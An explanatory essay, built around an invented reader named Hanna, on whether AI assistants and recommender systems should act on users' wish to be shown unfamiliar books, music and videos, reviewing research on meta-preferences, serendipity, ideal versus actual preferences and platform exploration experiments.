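# Should AI assistants honour users' wish to be shown the unfamiliar?

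## What is the wish to be shown the unfamiliar?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, usually running on a large language model, that answers questions, makes suggestions and carries out tasks for its user. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, songs, videos or books to show a person. Both rely heavily on what people chose before. Many people say they would like something different, such as music from outside their usual genres or books they would normally ignore. But they often keep choosing what they already know, so it is unclear what a helpful system should offer them.

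Suppose Hanna reads crime novels and listens to folk music. She tells her assistant that she is in a rut and wants books and music she would never pick for herself. The assistant suggests a crime novel by an author she has not read, a new album by a folk singer, a popular book about mosses, a volume of Portuguese poetry, a free jazz record and some Malian guitar music. Hanna reads the crime novel, plays the folk album and leaves the rest alone. A month later she makes the same request, and the same thing happens.

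### What Hanna said and what she chose

Hanna's preference for crime novels over poetry is a first-order preference, a preference about things. Her wish to be someone who sometimes reads poetry is a second-order preference, or meta-preference, because it is about her own preferences and choices. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of what a person is. If Hanna still has her wish after thinking it over, it is a reflective wish, whereas a complaint at the end of a dull week may not be.

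Preferences can also be classified by how other people could find out about them. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. Hanna states her second-order wish and reveals her first-order preference, but the reverse is also possible. For example, someone who says "I like crime novels" is stating a first-order preference, while someone who pays in advance for a term of poetry classes is revealing a second-order one.

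Both sorts of evidence have faults. People may misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway the answer, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out. Choices can mislead because people choose only among the options they notice. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts such choices with the ones people would make with better information, more options and enough self-control. Hanna may have skipped the guitar record simply because she could tell nothing about it from the title.

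There is also the ideal preference, which is what a person says she would ideally want to choose, as opposed to what she feels like choosing now. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) measured both by showing people posts of news articles and asking, on a 100-point scale, how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. Their example is a reader who would ideally read even-handed political reporting but feels drawn to clickbait. Hanna's wish is less specific than these ratings of individual articles. She cannot have a particular book in mind, because she is asking for things she does not know about.

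Recommender systems mostly work from engagement, meaning any use the system can record, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. A common technique, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who behaved alike in the past will like the same things. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has largely given up on users' ratings of content because they predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but a system that predicted Hanna's behaviour perfectly would keep offering her crime novels.

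*Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation* (Wilten, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for public libraries. The library has records of loans but no ratings, so an algorithm uses all readers' loans to predict what each one will borrow. The software then takes a reader's five top predictions and five latest loans, finds the genres, subjects and authors that occur most often among them, and makes a scrollable row for each. It fills every row with up to fifteen books that the reader has not borrowed. In this basic version, which the researchers later modified to add variety, Hanna would get a row of crime novels, all new to her.

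An assistant can do something similar in plain language. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT a list of items that a user liked, told it to act as a recommender system and asked for fifty suggestions. The models they used are old, but the mechanism is general. Assistant memory, which is information about a user stored for later conversations, can supply the list without Hanna typing it. How far this narrows what people see needs to be tested by experiment. Unlike a log of clicks, memory can also include Hanna's own request for something else.

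The two sorts of system now overlap. Spotify works inside ChatGPT, so listeners can ask for music in words. Spotify also lets listeners exclude tracks from the "taste profile" it keeps on them, which gives them a limited way to indicate that those choices are poor evidence of what they like.

### New items and unfamiliar kinds

Four terms are common in research on this subject, and people use them loosely. Novelty means that an item is new to the person. Diversity means that the items offered differ from one another. Serendipity is a lucky encounter with something refreshing and enriching that the person was not looking for. Exploration means showing or trying options of uncertain value to learn about them.

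Wilten and colleagues give a sense of how software might tell these apart. They score the similarity of two books as

(author + 2 × genre + subject + 2 × age group + medium + fiction) / 8,

where each term runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a full match). Compare Hanna's last crime novel with another by an author she has never read. If the two books match on genre, age group, medium and fiction but share no subject headings, they score 6/8. The book about mosses matches only on age group and medium and scores 3/8. Both are equally novel to her. A list is diverse, in their usage, when the books on it are unlike each other, and serendipitous when they are unlike what the reader has borrowed. Six volumes of Portuguese poetry would therefore make a list with little diversity that was, for Hanna, thoroughly unfamiliar.

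Other researchers use the same words for different quantities. Di Palma and colleagues use "diversity" to mean how much of the catalogue a system suggests across all its users. A service could score well on that measure by suggesting only crime to crime readers and only poetry to poetry readers, even though no reader would be shown anything outside their usual genre. A claim that a system "increases diversity" therefore needs checking for whether it means the variety each user sees or the variety across all users.

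Exploration can likewise succeed without benefiting the user. *PIE* (2023), a paper on large recommender systems, describes a user who would enjoy basketball videos but has never seen one on the platform, so the system has no data that would reveal the interest. The paper therefore recommends showing people some topics about which the system is less certain. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes the purpose as acquiring learning signals that fill gaps in the system's knowledge. If Hanna skips the free jazz, the exploration has still succeeded in that sense, because the system has a new data point, even though she has gained nothing.

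Serendipity is the hardest of the four to define. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) cites an early definition by the computer scientist Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues, in which a serendipitous recommendation helps someone find a surprisingly interesting item they might otherwise have missed. Later researchers measured serendipity in so many ways that their results are difficult to compare. For *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), Binst, Michiels and Smets interviewed 17 frequent users of recommender systems in Belgium about discoveries they had valued. They built their categories from the answers and continued until further interviews no longer changed them.

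They found three components, each necessary and together sufficient. The encounter has to feel fortuitous, for instance because the item was unexpected, was hard to find alone, or brought out an interest the person had not noticed. It has to feel refreshing, which means the item is new to the person, is unusual for them, or revives an old taste. One man rediscovered Taylor Swift through a TikTok trend and later travelled to a concert. The encounter also has to feel enriching, which covers anything from sparking curiosity to showing someone a better way to cut a pineapple.

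Binst and colleagues distinguish between the novel and the unusual, which is useful for Hanna's case. One participant got into new wave through a Belarusian band that Spotify had played him, and now goes to a festival in The Hague every year. The band was new to him, but the style fitted his existing taste. The researchers call this taste-deepening serendipity. Another participant bought moccasins, a style he would never have considered, after a shopping site showed them to him, and he came to like them. The researchers call this taste-broadening serendipity. His case also illustrates retrospective endorsement, a person's later judgement that they are glad to have been shown something. Hanna's new crime novel might deepen her taste, and she might love it, even though it isn't what she asked for.

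The study shows that users draw these distinctions, and several of the seventeen participants described the lack of unusual things quite sharply. One compared his recommendations to "wearing blinkers". The sample is too small and narrow to show how common any of these experiences are, since all the participants were in Belgium and none was over sixty.

Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, turned the scheme into a questionnaire. They tested it in three rounds of interviews, 27 in total, in which people thought aloud while answering questions about a browsing session they had just finished, and they rewrote the questions that people misread. They replaced the words "new" and "familiar" because respondents too often took them to be about how unusual an item was, rather than whether the person had come across it before. The final version asks separately about items "I did not know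 about yet" and about things different from "my typical preferences". A user's request to an assistant for "something new" is ambiguous in the same way.

The scoring is strict. A condition counts as met if the person at least somewhat agrees with any one of the statements for it, but every condition that defines an experience must hold at once:

taste-broadening serendipity = at least one fortuitous condition AND unusual AND intriguing.

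Each condition must be met, because adding up points would let a very high score on one make up for a failure on another. So a free jazz record that surprised Hanna but bored her does not qualify, and neither does a gripping crime novel.

Binst and Smets also changed the definition of serendipity in a way that matters for requests like hers. The 2025 version required the encounter to be unintentional. Taken literally, this means a person who asks for a surprise can hardly have a serendipitous one. They dropped the requirement after considering a music app made for exploring outside one's usual taste. Its users set out to find unfamiliar music, yet a song that broadens their taste still seems serendipitous. They also dropped a rule that nothing about the experience may be negative, so a disturbing book can now count. The interviews establish that people understand the questions, but Binst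 and Smets leave open whether the questionnaire carries over from recommender systems to other digital systems.

The distinction between novel and unusual also explains why a short-video app's endless supply of new clips does not by itself meet Hanna's wish. She wants to be shown unfamiliar kinds of thing, and a clip she has never seen can still be of a familiar kind. One person whom Binst and Smets interviewed said that his YouTube session was all the same genre on different topics, and he disagreed that he had met anything different from what he normally watched. It is hard to decide how broad a "kind" should be, because an Icelandic crime novel may be unfamiliar to someone who reads only English crime novels but familiar to a librarian.

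### Three wishes that sound alike

Even when it is clear which kind of unfamiliar thing a user means, "show me things I would never pick" can express at least three wishes: to encounter new things, to come to like new things, or to explore for themselves.

The wish to encounter new things is the easiest to satisfy. Hanna wants to know what free jazz sounds like. If she plays one record and dislikes it, she has still learned what she wanted to know, and the assistant should move on to something else.

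Coming to like free jazz is slower. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight (2026) describes a formal model in which enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity, then falls as the style goes stale. Listeners may therefore not enjoy music at first even if they would later love it. Knight imagines a recommendation algorithm testing early hip-hop on disco and funk fans in 1978, recording low engagement and dropping it. This is a model and a thought experiment, but older work in psychology supports the idea that exposure builds liking. *Let Me Introduce You* (Binst, Maes and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study of a different remedy, introducing a song before playing it. The best predictor of taste-broadening serendipity was the listener's absorption in a story. Learning about the artist or the music's social setting had a weaker effect but was easier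 to bring about.

An assistant that thought Hanna wanted to come to like unfamiliar music would play her the same Malian guitarist on several evenings and explain something about the music each time. If she only wanted to hear new things, she would find this tiresome by the third evening. But if she did want to come to like the music, a different tradition every night would serve her badly, since she might hear thirty styles in a month and come to like none.

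Another wish is to do one's own exploring. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes an art-lover named Brandon who goes round every museum with an audio tour. Brandon looks only at the paintings it selects and the details it mentions, and he accepts its verdicts only once he can see the relevant qualities for himself. His judgements are sound and rest on his own experience, but Nguyen thinks he is missing something large, because the point of appreciating art is to investigate it. Nguyen compares it to a puzzle, where looking up the answer defeats the purpose.

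Nguyen's argument is about how people judge works, so applying it to how they find works extends it. The extension seems fair for Hanna if part of what she misses is spending an afternoon in a bookshop without knowing what she will take home. An assistant that picks the record, explains it and schedules the next one could broaden her taste efficiently and still leave her in Brandon's position.

Leaving Hanna alone with the catalogue may not help either. *Developing and Evaluating a Design Method for Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes an invented listener, Sascha, who is tired of the usual genres, searches Spotify's catalogue unaided, feels overwhelmed and returns to familiar music. In the story, a guided tour of new genres, with questions to prompt reflection, solves the problem. The designers wrote that ending themselves, so it is not evidence that such a tour works, but Sascha's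 predicament is believable. Nguyen does not object to audio tours as a starting point. An assistant might suggest a few places to begin and let Hanna explore from there.

As long as the assistant does what Hanna asked, none of this is paternalism, which means interfering with or steering a person's choices for their own good without their consent. But it is hard to know what she asked for, because her two months of refusals fit all three wishes. She may have read the descriptions, learned that such things exist and felt that was enough. She may need a fourth encounter with the guitarist before the music makes sense to her. Or she may have spent Saturday working through the jazz section of a record shop by herself, which her assistant would have no record of.

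## How far do people's clicks depart from what they say they want?

Hanna is invented, but researchers have found similar gaps between what real people choose and what they say they would like to choose, mostly in studies of news articles, social media posts and films. The gaps are often smaller than complaints about social media suggest, and very little of the evidence is about unfamiliar things.

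### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta and colleagues built two rival recommenders, one based on how much people actually wanted to read articles and the other on how much they ideally wanted to. They first asked 898 people how likely they were to read each of 52 posted articles now and how likely they were to save it for later, and then had them rate how much they actually and ideally wanted to read it. The researchers set aside ten articles on which the two ratings tended to diverge. For each, they trained one model to predict a person's actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating, using the read-now and save-for-later answers on the other 42. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

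The predictions were rough, off by about 25 points on average on a 100-point scale. Still, the article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing.

The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Each person responded to the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the ten articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random pick. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than the random pick on every measure. The two models often recommended the same article, so the main results come from the 2,504 people for whom their recommendations differed. In this group, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal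 finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Scores out of 7 unless marked | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
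| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People who got the ideal article were less keen to read it and enjoyed it less, but felt better off for reading it. Ten of the eleven registered predictions held. The one that failed was that the actual-preference group would be keener to read similar articles in future. Neither group was very enthusiastic, since 3.91 is just below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale.

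The percentages in the first row come from a forced choice, not from clicks in a feed. Participants had to read either the recommended article or one that the researchers would draw at random from the ten. Of the people offered their ideal article, 60% chose the random draw, as did 48% of the others. Some of them presumably disliked the look of the recommendation, while others may have wanted a surprise. The experiment cannot separate these two reasons.

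Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, because if only the willing had read it, the researchers would have been comparing two groups of volunteers who might have differed in many ways. But requiring everyone to read means that many of the people who felt better off would otherwise have skipped the article. Khambatta and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on having chosen to read, so forced reading probably didn't create the effect.

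The table does not account for lower uptake. We can roughly estimate its effect by assuming that a score of 1 means no benefit, that people who choose an article benefit as much as the average reader did, and that people who turn it down get nothing. The ideal articles then deliver 0.40 × 2.91 ≈ 1.16 points per person offered one, and the actual-preference articles deliver 0.52 × 2.20 ≈ 1.14, so the advantage almost disappears. These assumptions are crude, but a service that cannot make people read would probably see less of the benefit than the table suggests. Uptake does not affect the ratings people gave before reading, when they already found the ideal recommendations more helpful, by 4.32 to 3.83, and thought better of the company's motives.

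Unexpectedly, among participants who had turned the recommendation down, those who then read an ideal-preference article were more inclined to read similar articles in future than those who read an actual-preference one, by 0.27 points. There was no such difference among participants who had accepted the recommendation. The statistical test for this contrast was borderline, so it is only a hint that people who skip what they asked for sometimes have to try it before they want more of it.

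The experiment also lasted a single session, in which people read one short article and answered questions about it straight away. Their answers about using the service again are predictions, and nobody checked whether they would still want finance tips after a month of them. Feeling better off a minute after reading also doesn't show that the article did any good, since people may just know that finance tips are supposed to be good for them.

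The training data offer some support for that suspicion. Compared with giving everyone the most popular article, tailoring the choice to the individual raised actual ratings by 6.6 points but ideal ratings by only 3.2. One explanation is that people's ideal preferences were more alike than their actual ones, at least for these ten articles. People may sincerely hold an ideal that nearly everyone shares, but they may also express it because they think they ought to.

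### What people want from a feed

Because Khambatta and colleagues selected articles with large gaps, their experiment cannot show how large the gap is in an ordinary feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used tweets that people were about to see anyway. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

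Overall, people very slightly preferred the tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm to those in the plain chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the algorithm selected were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selection as a whole left people feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted in politics, but a tolerable guide elsewhere.

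How closely people's behaviour matches their stated values also depends on the kind of behaviour. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the posts the algorithm promoted from among these. Likes and reposts also fitted people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies hardly fitted them at all.

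Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, since X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They did not test that mechanism directly, and their data on individual behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people. Following an account, reposting a joke and replying in anger are all choices, but a finding that "behaviour" departs from stated wishes may apply to only one of them.

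If engagement is a doubtful guide, posts could instead be ranked by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly twenty tweets that each person had judged. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random, became a "stated preference timeline". Its tweets expressed less anger, more happiness and less partisanship than those in the algorithm's feed.

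When people could reject tweets one at a time, their feeds became calmer but also more one-sided, which counts against the hope that stated preferences would broaden what people see. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

This was an exploratory analysis of a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had selected. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The researchers also tried a version that used hostility towards the other side to break ties, which reduced that hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. So a ranking can avoid the one-sidedness if it is designed to.

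*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared how young American adults responded to a feed with what they said they wanted in one. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and respond instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality categories, which included reliable news outlets, fact-checkers and science pages, but their responses in the one-minute feed showed no such preference.

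The study's design partly produced that difference. The results come from 20 people, and the researchers had excluded anyone who showed no gap, so the study cannot show how common gaps are. They turned away only four people for this reason, while 34 qualified, but qualifying was easy. People only had to engage with a low-quality kind of post and then give that kind one coin or none, and an even split of ten coins over eight posts gives each post only 1.25. Asking people to hurry in one task and deliberate in the other probably widened the gap as well.

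The interviews that followed are more useful here. Each participant picked an imaginary user, such as a curious 18-year-old with no settled politics, and built a feed for that user out of 15 posts. Participants mentioned balance and accuracy more than any other values. One put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the user would not constantly see one kind of thing. On average, the feeds were about as politically varied as one that ranked the same mixed pool of posts by popularity, and their sources were more trustworthy.

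These participants may have kept both sides, when Twitter users had dropped one, because they were a different and much smaller group, or because the task differed. The Twitter users judged single tweets for themselves, whereas Kim and colleagues asked people to arrange a whole feed for somebody else. It is easier to choose variety for others than to accept it oneself. One participant disliked posts that tell people they are wrong, yet included some for an imaginary user who wanted to hear from both sides.

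Hanna's request falls between these two tasks. She is asking for herself, but about the selection as a whole, and she can sincerely want a more varied selection even if no single item appeals to her. An assistant that checked her wish by asking "Would you like this free jazz record?" and then "Would you like this book about mosses?" might be refused each time and wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind. One of the young adults suggested something closer to what she needs, a "temperature" slider that sets how varied a feed should be.

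### Films for tonight and films for later

People choose differently for the future than for the present. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, tested this with real choices between highbrow films, such as *Schindler's List*, and lowbrow ones, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. When people picked a film for the same night, 66% chose a lowbrow one. The figure was 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

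Two tendencies affected these choices. People are more willing to take on something demanding when it is some way off. They also seek variety when they choose several items together, so someone who has picked a comedy for tonight may add a serious drama for Wednesday partly because it is different. Read and colleagues predicted both effects and found them in the film experiment and in another with lottery tickets. They asked whether choosing in advance or choosing on the spot comes closer to what people "really" want. The experiments cannot settle that, since people can misjudge how much variety they will enjoy.

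An online rental service offers a natural version of the same test, because customers choose films days or weeks before they watch them. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company, over four months in 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, kept up to three discs at a time for as long as they liked, and queued the films they wanted next.

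The researchers asked 145 volunteers to rate films on how much they felt they should watch them and how much they wanted to, then subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score. Five hundred of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalogue. A statistical model then used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, was at the "should" end, and *Alien vs. Predator* was near the "want" end.

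Customers put off the worthy films, but only slightly. A film one standard deviation further towards "should" stayed in the home about 2% longer. By that estimate, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films one after the other, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the first was worthier and 11.3% of the time if the second was.

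Those effects are small and concern delay. Customers eventually sent the documentaries back, although we can't tell from the records whether they had watched them. The delay also shrank as customers gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues interpret this as people learning about their own habit of putting things off, but customers may equally have learned which worthy films to leave out of the queue. Either way, Hanna's two months of neglect is a much bigger gap than the typical one in these data.

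### How much of this concerns the unfamiliar?

Most of these studies are about quality, worthiness or hostility rather than unfamiliarity. For Hanna, a prize-winning crime novel would be worthy but thoroughly familiar, and a romance about ice hockey players would be unfamiliar without being worthy. She might ignore a volume of Portuguese poetry because it is poetry, because it is Portuguese, or because it looks like hard work.

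Other recorded features being equal, Quickflix's Australian customers kept foreign films about 5% longer and Australian films about 3% longer. The effect for foreign films was one of the clearest of any genre. Reluctance to face the unfamiliar could explain it, but would not readily explain why customers also kept Australian films longer. Subtitles might account for the first result, and a sense of duty towards the national cinema might account for the second. The researchers did not measure whether a film was unusual for the particular customer, so it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity played a part.

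*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) describes the nearest case, a 53-day deployment of a film recommender with 22 participants in six countries and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. Participants could switch at any time between a standard personalised ranking and a diversified one that devoted 60% of the list to varying the genres. They clicked on 65.4% of the standard recommendations and 62.1% of the diversified ones.

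Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation but value being able to choose diversity. Their evidence that people prefer personalisation is weak. They report no significance test for the difference between the two rankings. If the 1,867 recommendations had been split evenly between the rankings and every click had been independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. People also decided when to switch rankings, so they may have been in different moods when using each one. Finally, the conclusion treats clicks as preferences, an assumption that all of the research above calls into question.

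The evidence for the second half is 248 changes to settings, an average satisfaction score of 3.93 out of 5 and a few appreciative comments. These show that participants used the controls and mostly liked the system. They are weaker evidence that participants wanted variety, because the researchers do not say how many of the changes were switches to the diversified ranking.

Diversifying most of the list reduced clicks by only about one in twenty. If that held up in a larger trial, a service could offer variety to those who ask for it with very little loss of engagement. But diversity in this system meant a mix of genres within the list, so someone who already watches everything from westerns to musicals could get a diversified list with nothing unfamiliar on it.

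Some of the other findings should carry over to unfamiliar things. Khambatta and colleagues showed that people can feel better off for following a recommendation they would otherwise turn down, so Hanna's refusals do not prove that she would have gained nothing from the poetry. The film studies suggest that she might answer differently if her assistant asked on Sunday what she would like to hear on Thursday. This would apply only if unfamiliar things are like serious documentaries, which require effort first and bring a reward later. That is plausible for free jazz, but much less so for the hockey romance.

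The size of the benefit does not carry over to unfamiliar music, because finance tips give people an obvious reason to feel better off, while a record that Hanna listens to once and dislikes gives her none. Ratings of single items may not carry over either, since Hanna can hardly say how much she would ideally like to hear Malian guitar music if she doesn't know what it sounds like.

None of these researchers studied what people do with unfamiliar items after asking to see them. To do that, they would have to record requests like Hanna's, offer items that vary independently in how worthy and how unfamiliar they are, and let people ignore all of them. Some months later, they would have to ask people what they were glad to have tried.

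## What happens when recommenders show people more unfamiliar things?

Video, music and shopping services have tested this on a very large scale. They usually pick users at random, show them more items from outside their history and compare them with users who get the normal service. Most people tolerate small amounts of unfamiliar material, and some measures of use rise slightly. But the services did not ask which users wanted it, and much of what they count as unfamiliar is close to what the person already watches or buys.

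### Who gains from exploration?

The usual method is an A/B test, which splits users at random into two groups, changes the service for one group and compares the results. Exploration makes the comparison harder to interpret because it can benefit the person who sees the unfamiliar item, while the data it produces can benefit everyone else who uses the service, including those in the other group.

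In *PIE*, Mahajan and colleagues at Meta separated the two effects with a four-group experiment on Facebook Watch, a video service with more than 1.25 billion monthly viewers. For each person, the system found creators the person had never engaged with but who were a few steps away in the network of shared audiences. It chose among them by Thompson sampling, a standard method for deciding when to try an uncertain option.

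Suppose a service estimates a 60% chance that Hanna will play a folk album, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 40% chance that she will play a free jazz record, with a standard deviation of 20. An ordinary ranker always puts the folk album first. Thompson sampling draws a random value from a bell curve around each estimate and ranks the albums by those values, so the jazz record comes first about one time in six. As Hanna responds, the curves narrow, and the jazz record either rises in the ranking or drops out of it.

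A well-tuned ranker pushes uncertain videos down the list, so the researchers added a component that inserted exploratory videos until they made up about 6% of what people saw. They also trained two versions of the ranking model on equal amounts of data, only one of which included people's responses to exploratory videos. Each version served two groups, only one of which saw exploratory videos.

The main measure was the "strong creator connection", which a person forms by engaging with the same creator a minimum number of times within a set number of days. Meta does not disclose either number. The table shows results after four weeks for three of the groups, compared with the group that saw no exploratory videos and had the model without the extra data.

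| Group | Strong connections | Strong connections with new creators | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the videos, and the model learned from responses | +3.50% | +0.85% | No clear change |
| Saw the videos, but the model did not learn | +0.55% | +0.11% | −0.53% |
| Saw no such videos, but the model learned | No clear change | No clear change | +0.28% |

The immediate effect of exploration, shown in the second row, was that people engaged slightly less when one video in seventeen was exploratory. The third row shows a small benefit to people who saw no exploratory videos but whose model had learned from other people's responses. Combining the two, as in the first row, produced far more strong connections than the other two rows added together. Presumably, when someone enjoyed a new creator, the model could learn from that and offer more of that creator's videos. By the same logic, a single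 free jazz record would do little for Hanna if her assistant did not retain her response.

It is less clear how much of the 3.50% rise came from discovery. Connections with new creators are a subset of all strong connections, so a 0.85% rise in them can explain at most a quarter of the total rise. The rest of the added connections were with creators the person had engaged with recently. The experiment may have introduced some of these creators a week or two earlier, but Meta does not say how long a creator counts as new. Exploration had no significant effect on whether people kept returning to the service.

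### Effects that an ordinary test misses

Even an experiment with four groups misses some effects of exploration, because all the groups share one catalogue. If exploration helps an obscure video find an audience, the video becomes popular with everyone, and the difference between the groups disappears. To avoid this, Su and colleagues at Google divided the videos as well as the users in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, a study of a short-video platform. For example, 5% of users could see only one 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users only a different 5%.

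For one group, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it no longer qualified for these slots, and the researchers tracked how it did without them. In this group, 119% more videos than in the comparison group went on to get over 100 positive responses within a week, and 54% more got over ten million within three months.

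So ordinary ranking had been hiding many videos that people would like. Showing those videos helps the people who make them, but viewers did not necessarily see unfamiliar kinds of video, because the system chose new and little-watched videos that resembled what each person had watched before. For Hanna, this would mean more crime novels, but lesser-known ones.

To test whether viewers benefit from a larger pool of successful videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each person in one group for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more and as the weeks went on. They conclude that exploration raises satisfaction in the long run by enlarging the pool.

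This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. Hiding videos at random removes people's favourites as well as possible surprises, so the result is better evidence for the value of a large catalogue than for the value of an unfamiliar one. The researchers accept that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows. Satisfaction is also not measured directly, because the platform predicts it from surveys and applies the prediction to people who never answered one.

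In another of their tests, which concerns viewers more directly, the platform used a form of Thompson sampling to rank videos for a small share of users for six weeks. They responded positively to 1.25% more topics than the comparison group, or one extra topic for someone who already liked eighty. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. Su and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that people found new interests and that users of short-video services like fresh videos. The second reason would have nothing to do with unfamiliar topics.

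They also reproduced Meta's finding about data using a different method. They trained one ranking model on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who had not, then ran both without any further exploration. Predicted satisfaction was higher with the first model, and the gap grew over three months. A platform therefore has a reason to explore regardless of what its users want, and the amount of exploration that best improves its data may differ from the amount Hanna would choose.

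### Letting a language model pick the new interest

A recommender that learns only from its own records tends to suggest moves between topics that many of its users have already made. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, tried to avoid this by using a language model's general knowledge. They sorted a platform's short videos into 761 topics. Given two topics from a person's recent viewing, Google's Gemini Pro model proposed a third that would be new to them. In one example, the person had been watching videos about buses and tropical fruit, and the model proposed sea life. An ordinary recommender then picked videos within the new topic.

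The researchers first trained the model on 7,610 real cases in which a viewer had taken up a new topic. They used ten cases for each topic because the model kept proposing the same few topics when the sample was unbalanced. In live tests, the system recommended more videos from topics the viewer had never watched than any of the platform's existing recommenders. Viewers responded to these videos about as positively as to recommendations from models that stick to familiar topics. More people watched a wide range of topics in a given week, and total watch time rose.

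In the follow-up, *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a newer Gemini model four frames from each video so that it could use what the video looked like. The model described the video a person had just watched and then proposed a topic to follow it. During a live test of more than 30 days, the number of people who spent over ten minutes a day on the platform rose. Both teams show their live gains in charts but don't state how large they were.

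Their definition of serendipity is much looser than the one Binst and colleagues drew from interviews. They call a recommendation serendipitous if it belongs to the same broad topic as the video just watched but a different narrow topic. If folk and free jazz were both narrow topics within music, free jazz would count as serendipitous after a folk song, even for a viewer who listens to free jazz every day. A poetry reading would not count, because it falls outside music. The platform's records showed that people were more satisfied with these recommendations than with more of the same, but this does not establish how they would respond to less closely related videos.

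The live test's measure of novelty has a similar problem. It is the share of the model's recommendations that none of the platform's other recommenders had made, so an item can count as novel even if the viewer already knows it.

More recent field tests have had similar results. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) describes a language model that picks serendipitous products for the home page of Taobao, the Chinese shopping app. The share of displayed products that were serendipitous rose by only 5.7%, but clicks on them rose by 29.56% and purchases by 27.6%, with little effect on total revenue. If the total number of products displayed stayed the same, each serendipitous product got about 23% more clicks than before, and most of the improvement came from choosing unfamiliar products better rather than showing more of them.

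*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a test on a tenth of the users of Dewu, another Chinese shopping app. A language model used each person's searches over the past 30 days to guess up to 16 further interests. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.62% and 4.85%, while the measures of engagement rose by 0.3% or less. Once people had responded to a new kind of product, the app's other recommenders began to detect that interest too, which is consistent with the Meta results.

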